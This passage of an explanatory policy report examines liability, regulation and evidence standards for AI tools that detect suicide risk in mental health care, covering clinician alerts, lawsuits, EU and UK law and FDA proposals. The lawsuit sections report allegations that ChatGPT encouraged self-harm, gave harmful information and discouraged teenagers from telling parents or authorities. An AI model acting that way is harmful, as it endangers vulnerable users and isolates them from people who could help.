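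In the UK, that record could matter under human rights law as well as in negligence. *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012) concerned a voluntary psychiatric patient whom a hospital had allowed to go home. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had to take reasonable steps against a "real and immediate" risk to her life that it knew of or ought to have known of. It is less clear whether this duty extends to outpatients. If it does, a family could argue that a clinic ought to have known of a risk its software had flagged.

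A clinic's promises also affect its liability. US courts can hold an organisation liable if it undertakes to protect someone and does so carelessly, particularly if the person relied on that protection. A clinic that advertises round-the-clock monitoring is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one that tells patients nobody reads messages overnight. The family must still prove that an earlier reply would probably have prevented the harm, which is often the hardest part.

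Paying a crisis service to answer overnight alerts is better than switching the tool off at night to avoid creating evidence, which would protect only the clinic. At the very least, the clinic can reply automatically to every out-of-hours message, whatever its score, saying when someone will read it and giving a crisis number. Patients whom the tool misses then get the number too.

### What clinicians do with alerts

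Even when clinicians are on duty, they ignore many alerts. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025). The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological conditions increase that risk.

The researchers' model used medical records, not messages. At check-in, it used each patient's diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate their chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. It flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits where that chance was at least 2%. The software then randomly assigned each flagged visit to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or a small notice in the patient's record that the clinician could easily overlook.

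| | Pop-up | Notice in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinical notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In similar visits a year earlier, without any alert, 8% of notes contained an assessment. The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did, while the quiet notice seems to have been no more effective than no alert. Even with the pop-up, clinicians chose not to assess the patient in 58% of visits. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since clinicians had information from seeing the patient that the model lacked.

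Deciding to assess a patient without recording an assessment could cause legal trouble. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 121 of the pop-up visits, but in 58 of those their notes contain no assessment. If one of those patients had later come to harm, the medical centre would have had proof that its software warned the clinician and that the clinician agreed to do an assessment, but no record of one. Walsh and colleagues met the centre's lawyers before the trial to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians.

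The records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The patients' average estimated risk was about 3.4%, so if the estimates had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, for example because another hospital treated the patient, and the assessments may have helped a few people, but the gap is so large that the model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. A clinician who learns this from experience has good reason to take the next alert less seriously.

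Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less and less to warnings because so many are false. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study that had measured the burden of alerts or asked what threshold staff could cope with. It suggests setting the threshold so that the number of alerts is sustainable, for example by flagging only the few percent of patients at highest risk each week. This would miss more people, and a patient's chance of being flagged could depend on how many other patients are unwell that week.

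Automation bias causes the opposite mistake, because staff stop worrying about patients the tool hasn't flagged. An alert-based trial like Vanderbilt's can't detect this because it follows only flagged patients. According to the FDA's minutes, Tom Maddox, one of the agency's advisers, argued that reminders alone can't overcome the bias and that regulators may need to limit what software is allowed to do.

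No trial has yet established that suicide-risk alerts prevent suicide. Vanderbilt's trial was far too small to do so, as Walsh and colleagues acknowledge. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one, which is introducing a model based on medical records in mental health clinics at three US health systems. It will compare rates of suicide attempts with those under usual care. A similar trial of a tool that reads messages would be more useful to clinics than another accuracy study.

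### What makes human review real

Of the 143 state bills mentioned earlier that could affect mental health AI, 49 required a person to monitor, approve or take part in the service, according to *Governing AI in Mental Health* by Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues. Only six explicitly required oversight by a licensed mental health professional. A bill that requires only "a human" could be satisfied by someone who approves the AI's outputs without reviewing them.

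The qualifications a reviewer needs depend on the task. A trained volunteer can decide that a message about a missed bus is a joke, but deciding that a patient in distress can safely wait until Monday requires clinical training. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the conversation around the flagged message and a way to contact the person who sent it.

Staffing is the most expensive part of responding to alerts. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the clinic receives 160 correct alerts a month and that 47% of its alerts are correct. It then receives about 340 alerts a month, or 11 a day. At 15 minutes each, these take less than three hours a day. But a week has 168 hours, so having one person available at all times takes more than four full-time posts, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Small clinics would need to share this cover.

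At the FDA committee's meeting, one member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-review rule with too few reviewers. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI has a licensed counsellor step in when its app detects a risk of harm, replied that rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable if they can't keep up. The staffing requirement makes sense, but holding licence holders accountable is harder to justify unless they control the budget, because a nurse who faces 200 alerts in a shift did not decide how many nurses to hire.

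Reviewers also need the power to dismiss an alert or to act on a message that the software did not flag. Whether they use this power depends on how their employer reacts to mistakes. If managers blame a nurse for dismissing an alert that turns out to be right, but never for ordering an unnecessary welfare check, the nurse will probably start approving every alert.

### Developer, deployer or clinician

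Who answers for a failure depends on what went wrong. In the United States, the most likely outcomes are:

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer | Main legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads an alert and does nothing | The nurse and the clinic | Malpractice |
| An alert arrives when nobody is on duty | The clinic | Negligence |
| The tool misses the kind of message it was sold to catch | The developer, and the clinic if it stopped reading unflagged messages | Product liability; malpractice |
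| A company exaggerates how well its chatbot detects a crisis | The company | Consumer protection |
| A school ignores an alert about a pupil | The school, unless it has immunity | Negligence |

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. In the US, the usual claims are that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. In many states the person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Developers of clinical software commonly defend themselves by arguing that software is a service and not a product, or that they adequately warned the clinician, whose job was to pass the warnings on to the patient. A developer that discloses the tool's miss rate strengthens the second defence and makes it harder for a clinic to justify relying on alerts alone.

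Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault.

The FDA's advisers discussed who should bear the loss but didn't settle the question. One member, Dr Clarkson, asked whether responsibility would lie with developers, clinicians or patients. Nicholas Jacobson, from the Therabot trial, answered that developers should be mainly accountable when a tool directly causes harm, although misuse by others complicates matters. He also warned against expecting perfection and suggested judging these tools against human performance, as people do with self-driving cars.

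Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that deployers currently usually bear the liability because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system that covers doctors. He called for ways to estimate the risk as insurers do, and for agreements under which one party covers another's losses.

Jacobson's principle works best for faults that only the developer could have found, such as a model's failure on a dialect it was never tested on. The clinic should answer for what it controls, including staffing and whether anyone reads unflagged messages. In practice, contracts often decide who is liable, and a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a large software company. Legislators have paid little attention to the question. Only 16 of the 143 bills that Shumate and colleagues examined dealt with malpractice or the allocation of liability.

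### Families' lawsuits against chatbot companies

The main court cases concern what chatbots wrote to people in crisis, and only some also concern alerts. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its companion chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether Character Technologies was liable.

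The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case against the company. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

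If the parents prove the allegation about the flags, the case will test whether a company that detects a possible crisis must respond. A ruling for the parents could push chatbot companies to act on alerts. It could also give them a reason to detect less, unless the law requires detection, as it now does in New York and California.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' description of eight of them. Five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. Four include claims of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness without further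 proof. The state laws on companion chatbots took effect after these deaths but could support such claims in later cases.

Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says the claims over one young man's death in August 2025 include assisting suicide, wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. The group is suing for money and court orders that would change the product.

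Coordinated cases had risen to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None seems to have reached a verdict. The families must still persuade a court that ChatGPT's design caused the deaths, which is difficult when a person had other reasons for despair.

People who win a lawsuit may not collect damages if the company can't pay. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy, which pauses most private lawsuits against a company, though states can usually continue theirs.

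### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general rely mainly on consumer-protection law. It can be enough for them to show that a company misled the public about safety or treated users unfairly, and they don't have to prove that its chatbot caused a particular death.

Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character Technologies in early 2026, according to *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first state lawsuit against the company. Florida alleges that the defendants ignored safety warnings and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office,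 2026). The state is seeking damages and an end to these practices.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

Eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. OpenAI says in the same article that its version for teenagers has safeguards against self-harm content, that users under 18 need a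 parent's permission, and that it wants industry-wide rules.

The states are asking for civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Of these, the court orders could matter most for risk tools. In August 2026 Meta settled claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures. A similar settlement could require OpenAI to detect users in crisis in a particular way, without a vote by any legislature. No court seems to have ruled on liability in the states' cases against OpenAI.

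Consumer-protection law also applies to the developer in the running example. If the developer advertises that its tool "detects suicide risk" but has tested only whether the tool finds messages that mention suicide, a state could call the claim deceptive even if no patient has been harmed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI and software that people use through the internet. US courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products generally stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

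An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The harm can be death, physical injury or "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Someone who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after a false alarm sends the police to their home could have a claim, but embarrassment or ordinary distress is not enough. A person can claim compensation for a leaked or wrongful score under the GDPR, which covers distress.

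A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This could matter for a risk tool sold to prevent suicide, since a missed crisis would count as evidence of a defect. The developer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect tool, and that it told the clinic how often the tool misses people.

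Proving what went wrong inside a language model would be hard for a bereaved family, so the directive helps in two ways:

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The developer can try to rebut this.

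The developer remains responsible for updates that it controls, and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that doesn't update its tool for years as teenagers' slang changes could therefore be liable for risks the tool misses. The supplier of a language model inside the tool can also be liable if the model is defective. Neither company can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

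The clinic and the school are not liable under the directive unless they substantially modify the tool. Claims against them for poor staffing or ignored alerts depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove such claims when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new directive doesn't bind the UK, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old one. That Act covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether software that someone downloads or uses online counts. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

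### Does official approval protect a company?

Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies may use the agency's authorisation as a shield, which would make it harder for harmed patients to get compensation. He was speaking about autonomous products, which diagnose or treat people without a clinician.

In the US, patients' ability to sue a device's maker under state law depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements. Makers get much less protection for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product, as the Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The law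 is less settled for De Novo devices, the likely category for the clinic's tool.

The FDA is most likely to demand premarket approval if staff don't read the unflagged messages, so the tool with the least human oversight could have the strongest protection from lawsuits. Companies can fairly argue that a jury, which sees only the patient who died, is badly placed to second-guess experts who weighed the benefits for all patients. But the experts do this before the product goes on sale, and the tool can become less accurate afterward as people's language changes.

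European law protects companies less. A certificate from a notified body doesn't prevent a claim, and a developer can use compliance as a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. If the developer broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective.

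## Should governments set requirements, and how can these keep pace?

Governments have good reason to set requirements for risk tools, and the requirements should be strictest where a score decides who gets help. A tool that lets a clinic leave some messages unread needs strong evidence before anyone relies on it. Much less evidence is needed for one that only shows a helpline banner, and a slow approval process could mean that fewer people see the banner. Developers change their software far more often than legislatures change the law, so there should be a way to update the requirements without passing a new law.

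### The case for public rules

The argument for public requirements rests on four claims:

1. The people who buy or use a risk tool can't tell whether it works.
2. When the tool fails, the harm falls on people in crisis, who seldom chose it.
3. Companies gain by describing their products vaguely.
4. No company has to pass, or even take, the tests that private groups have written.

If all four are true, a company that skips clinicians and testing charges less than one that pays for them, and customers can't see the difference. Competition then won't make the tools safer, but a rule that binds every company could.

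There is some evidence for each claim. Only three of the 29 vendors that Kleine and colleagues questioned supplied the missing details about their products, and those vendors sell to professionals. A chatbot user whose risk the software misses never learns of the mistake. Companies can benefit from vague claims because US device law depends on what they say a product does. A company that promises "support for your wellbeing" can avoid the FDA review that a company promising to detect suicidal crises would face. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A company that does badly on VERA-MH, Spring Health's open test, can keep the result private.

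The claim about buyers is weakest for large hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely themselves. Small clinics and school districts rarely have the staff to do that.

Lawsuits also put pressure on companies, but only after someone has come to harm. The families suing OpenAI in California are still waiting for a first verdict.

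### The case against

Opponents of regulation can point to the shortage of care. When the US lifeline left most of its incoming chats unanswered in 2020, the alternative to imperfect software was often no reply at all. If a tool works, each month it spends in review leaves people without its help, although nobody can name them. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, gives some idea of the possible benefit. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, participants with depression who used it for four weeks reported an average reduction in symptoms of about 51%, much more than people on a waiting list. The FDA's advisers pointed out that a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

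Review also costs money that small companies may not have. Kintsugi, which addressed the FDA's advisers, spent about seven years developing software to detect signs of depression in a person's voice. It sought FDA authorisation but closed in early 2026 without it, releasing most of its technology for anyone to use. Slingshot AI, which also addressed the advisers, had launched its chatbot Ash without authorisation and kept operating. By 2026, Ash had enough users for an audit of 20,000 conversations.

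Detailed rules go out of date too. If a regulator had written technical requirements in 2013, when Crisis Text Line opened, it might well have specified a list of crisis words. Developers would then have had to maintain the list for years after better methods existed.

Finally, a ban may push people toward worse alternatives. Illinois can stop psychologists from scanning messages for signs of crisis, but their patients can still confide in ChatGPT. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the Illinois ban has caused it.

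### Which arguments hold up

The evidence on whether rules keep products off the market is mixed. The FDA's public database listed more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The total passed 1,500 in 2026. Device review hasn't stopped companies from selling medical AI, but none of the listed devices is a generative AI product for mental health, and the count excludes products that developers abandoned.

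The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about seven months longer for approval than the next company did. Small firms were also less likely to go first. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many developers of generative AI are keeping to unregulated uses for now.

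Data-protection law is a harsher example. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left probably had little value, but many of the developers were small.

These findings support keeping compliance costs low for small firms, perhaps with public money for testing. They don't support having no rules, because the Kintsugi and Slingshot cases suggest that uneven rules also do damage. If a regulator asks for years of evidence from companies that make a medical claim and none from those that avoid making one, companies have a reason to avoid the claim.

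Some requirements are cheap enough for almost any developer or deployer to meet. A developer can publish what it counted as "risk" and how many cases its tool missed, and a deployer can say who receives the alerts and how fast they respond. These duties would have made sense for older tools that searched messages for listed words, and they still make sense for language models. Review before sale costs much more, and is easiest to justify when staff will stop reading the messages that the tool scores as low risk.

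### Why the law falls behind

Regulators designed device law for products that stay the same after approval. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the FDA acknowledged at the November 2025 meeting that its usual processes for static devices are poorly suited to rapidly changing AI. The FDA told its advisers in 2024 that older models are generally reproducible, meaning the same input gives the same output. A language model, however, can rate the same message differently on two attempts.

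The performance of such a tool can also change without any action by its developer. The supplier of the underlying language model may update it, or teenagers may adopt new slang. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, US quality rules require new testing after release when the design changes. New slang alone therefore does not trigger new testing.

Evidence about harm is also slow to gather. A study that links messages to later suicide attempts takes years, and the developer has usually replaced the model by the time the study is finished.

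Agencies develop policy in stages. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, companies had to infer the policy from individual decisions.

### Change plans

A change plan lets a developer agree on future updates with the regulator in advance. In the US it has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the developer can release it without a new review.

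For the clinic's tool, a plan might let the developer retrain the model every three months on new messages. Before each release, the developer would test the new version on a fixed set of clinician-labelled messages and on a fresh set from the past few weeks. It would release the update only if sensitivity stayed above 85% overall and did not fall for any age group. The plan would not cover selling the tool to schools, because that would be a new use.

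The FDA accepted its first change plans in 2020, as Covington notes, about three years before Congress expressly authorised them. One of the first was for Caption Health's software, which guides nurses and other non-specialists in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer planned and the assessor reviewed at the start.

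Change plans work less well when the developer doesn't control the change. If a supplier replaces the tool's language model, nobody could have described the new model's mistakes in advance. The developer can keep using the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, and insist on notice before an update. The chatbot company can't use a change plan at all, because only an authorised device can have one.

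### Supervised test schemes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before the rules for it are settled.

The AI Airlock, which the MHRA opened in 2024, is the UK's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. Its first group included software that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse, and a service that monitors how AI tools perform across hospitals. Each company works with the MHRA and the NHS on a specific problem, such as how to spot invented facts in a model's output. Taking part doesn't lead to approval, but the MHRA learns what evidence it can reasonably ask for. The lung-disease tool is the closest of these to one that assesses psychiatric risk, though hospital admissions are much easier to count than suicidal crises that nobody noticed.

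The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the deadline to 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The Act also lets participants reuse some personal data, under strict conditions, to develop AI in the public interest, including for health. That could help a developer who needs real messages to test a risk tool. Spain was first, and chose 12 high-risk systems for its pilot in 2025.

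Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to temporarily relax state rules for a company. Its first such agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellbeing chatbot that schools could offer to teenagers. The agreement gave the company a chance to correct a breach before facing penalties. The office was studying mental health chatbots at the time, and the experiment informed a statute unusually quickly, as the legislature passed House Bill 452 a few months later.

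All these schemes are small and voluntary. The companies that apply are probably more careful than average, and a regulator that has spent a year helping a company may find it harder to turn that company down later.

### Protection for companies that file a safety policy

Utah also gives chatbot suppliers a legal defence if they file a safety policy and follow it. Ohio has used the same idea for data security since 2018. A company sued there over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its written security programme followed a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. This costs the state little and rewards companies for preparing.

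The Ohio law relies on outside frameworks that experts had already written and revised. Risk tools have no equivalent because no published standard sets a pass mark, so a company could earn protection by following a weak policy that it wrote itself. A legislature could reduce the problem by withholding the defence from any company that hides its test results or knowingly leaves a serious fault in place.

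### Outcome reports, outside testing and registers

Reports help only if outsiders can compare them, and California's published counts of crisis notices won't make that possible. NHS Talking Therapies, England's national service for anxiety and depression, offers a better model. It asks patients to fill in the same questionnaires at nearly every session and publishes recovery rates for each local service, so a service with poor results can't hide them by treating fewer people or choosing its own measure.

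A comparable report on risk tools would give the number of people scanned, the number of alerts, the share of alerts that reviewers judged correct, and the response time. It would also give the number of crises that staff found in a random sample of unflagged messages, which is the most useful figure and the hardest to collect.

Outside testing usually has to be required by law, because companies have little reason to invite it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying serious risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. These access rules were written for social networks and search engines. Similar rules for psychiatric risk tools in general would have to protect messages that are far more private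 than posts.

Public registers are the simplest instrument. A nurse can look up a tool on the FDA's list of AI devices or, in Europe, in EUDAMED, but a parent won't find the software a school uses to scan pupils' messages on either, because it isn't a medical device. The UK requires government departments to describe in a public register the algorithms they use in dealing with the public. State schools don't have to take part, but extending the duty to them would cost little and would let pupils know that the software exists.

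### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

The fullest attempt so far to fit these instruments together is the FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that patients deserve an approach that "keeps pace" with the technology (FDA, 2026). *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, says that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. It also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need.

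The FDA suggests judging a generative AI function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone, as a cardiovascular risk score does.
- It directs someone to act, for example by urging them to seek emergency care.
- It acts itself, under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice about using hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though both only provide information. Similarly, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts emergency treatment for a stroke.

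Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. Functions that patients use directly may rank higher for harm, because patients can't check the answer. The FDA would also judge long conversations as a whole, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. It would count needless escalation as harm too, including a chatbot sending everyone to hospital.

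### Where the clinic and the chatbot company fall

| | A, the clinic's alert | B, the chatbot company's banner |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Tells a nurse which patient to contact | Suggests that the user call a crisis line |
| Independence | Directs action | Directs action, mildly |
| Harm if it misses a crisis | Severe | Severe |
| Harm if it is wrong about a crisis | A worrying phone call | Usually small |
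| Who can check the output | A nurse, for flagged messages only | Only the user |

The clinic tool's level of independence depends on how it delivers the score. A number in the patient's record, for a doctor to consider at the next appointment, resembles the cardiovascular score at the lowest level. An alert for a nurse to phone someone now is action-directing. If the software also moves messages with low scores to the bottom of the inbox, it has arguably started to act by itself, because nobody decided that those patients could wait. Since the harm on the other axis is severe, the tool belongs towards the riskier end of the grid.

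The chatbot company's banner is hard to place. Telling someone to call a crisis line is close to the FDA's example of urging someone to seek emergency care, and no professional reviews the software's output before the user sees it. A single position on the harm axis can't show that a false banner does little damage while a missed crisis can be fatal. If the company later contacted relatives or an ambulance automatically, the function would move to the top level of independence, and false alarms would become much more harmful.

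Under the FDA's grid, the banner deserves nearly as much attention as the clinic's alert. But it will probably get none, because the grid applies only to medical devices and most chatbot companies avoid becoming device makers. Covington points out that the paper does not help developers determine whether their product is a device. It also doesn't explain how the grid corresponds to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

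The paper also covers only generative AI. It would not apply to a clinic that used the telehealth company's old logistic regression for the same job, although a missed message would do the same harm.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA modeled its approach to evidence on how doctors qualify. A test can't cover everything people might type, just as a medical exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet. So the FDA would test a product on standard tasks, then confirm its performance in conditions closer to real care, and keep checking it afterwards. It would test the finished product as people use it, not just the language model.

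Innolitics lists ten things the first stage could measure. The most relevant to a risk tool is whether it recognises danger and escalates at the right time, which includes how long it takes to do so as a conversation develops and whether it reassures people too readily. Others cover false confidence, consistency when the same message is reworded, and performance across dialects and levels of literacy.

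The second stage has five methods, from the least demanding to the most:

1. testing on records of real patients
2. "shadow" use, in which the tool runs in a real clinic but staff don't see its output
3. conversations with trained actors
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a forward-looking study, sometimes a randomised trial

Shadow use suits the clinic's tool particularly well. Staff would read every message as usual while the software silently scored each one, so no patient would wait longer because of the test, and the clinic could count the crises the software would have missed.

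The FDA would also accept a language model as the judge of test results if it is independent of the companies involved. In the validation of VERA-MH, the judge models missed about a fifth of the most serious failures, which suggests caution. Innolitics says the judge should itself be validated against cases that humans have marked.

Developers who build on someone else's model often can't explain how it was trained. The FDA suggests that the model's maker could describe the training data, known failures and update plans in a confidential file that device developers could refer to. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that model makers have little incentive to file.

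### Less evidence before sale, more after it

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if the developer monitors the product more closely after sale, which is the most contested idea in the paper. This monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

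Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this industry since 2024, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no income yet. Monitoring after launch catches failures that nobody predicted. The argument is a good one for many devices, and a nightly test would quickly show that a supplier had changed its model without notice.

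Suicide-risk tools fit the argument badly because their worst mistakes, missed crises, are hard to detect. Suppose a clinic receives 100,000 messages a month, 200 of them from people in crisis, and the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The number of missed crises doubles from 40 to 80. If clinicians check a random 1,000 unflagged messages each month, they should expect to find 0.4 missed crises before the decline and 0.8 after it. They would find none in about two months out of three before the decline and in nearly half of all months after it, so they could conclude very little from a month without one. They would need to read about 25,000 unflagged messages to expect 10 missed crises before the decline and 20 after it.

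Correct alerts would also fall from 160 to 120, but a quiet month could cause the same drop. Checking messages that scored just below the threshold would find more misses for the same work, but it would overlook those the tool had scored as completely harmless. Developers should therefore still have to measure a risk tool's miss rate before sale, preferably through shadow use, and treat monitoring as an addition.

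The FDA may not make the trade in any case. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. The reported reluctance is an impression from experience, not a count of decisions.

### What the comments asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by the autumn, with conflicting advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The telehealth lobby ATA Action also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with change plans and test schemes run jointly by federal and state governments, according to Pennic's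 (2026) *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could now place similar products differently. It also warns that if a small change in a product's description brings a much heavier burden, developers will design to avoid crossing the boundary rather than to reduce risk. Device law already has this effect on mental health chatbots.

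The Chamber also objects to ranking a product as riskier simply because patients use it. It would consider how the output leads to a decision, including how urgent the decision is and who reviews it. That test is sensible for the clinic's tool, but it doesn't help a chatbot company, whose users in crisis have no reviewer.

Patient advocates want the FDA to widen its scope. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that companion chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health.

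### Products in use before authorisation

While it considers the comments, the FDA is already trying a version of the trade. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital devices to patients before the agency has authorised them. The pilot is meant to solve what ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which companies need data from real patients to get authorisation but need authorisation to reach those patients.

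The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires a company to be based in the US and its device to support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for one of several conditions, including depression and anxiety. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk. The company collects data on how patients do, reports perhaps every six months, and eventually applies for authorisation in the normal way. The FDA expects to choose about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

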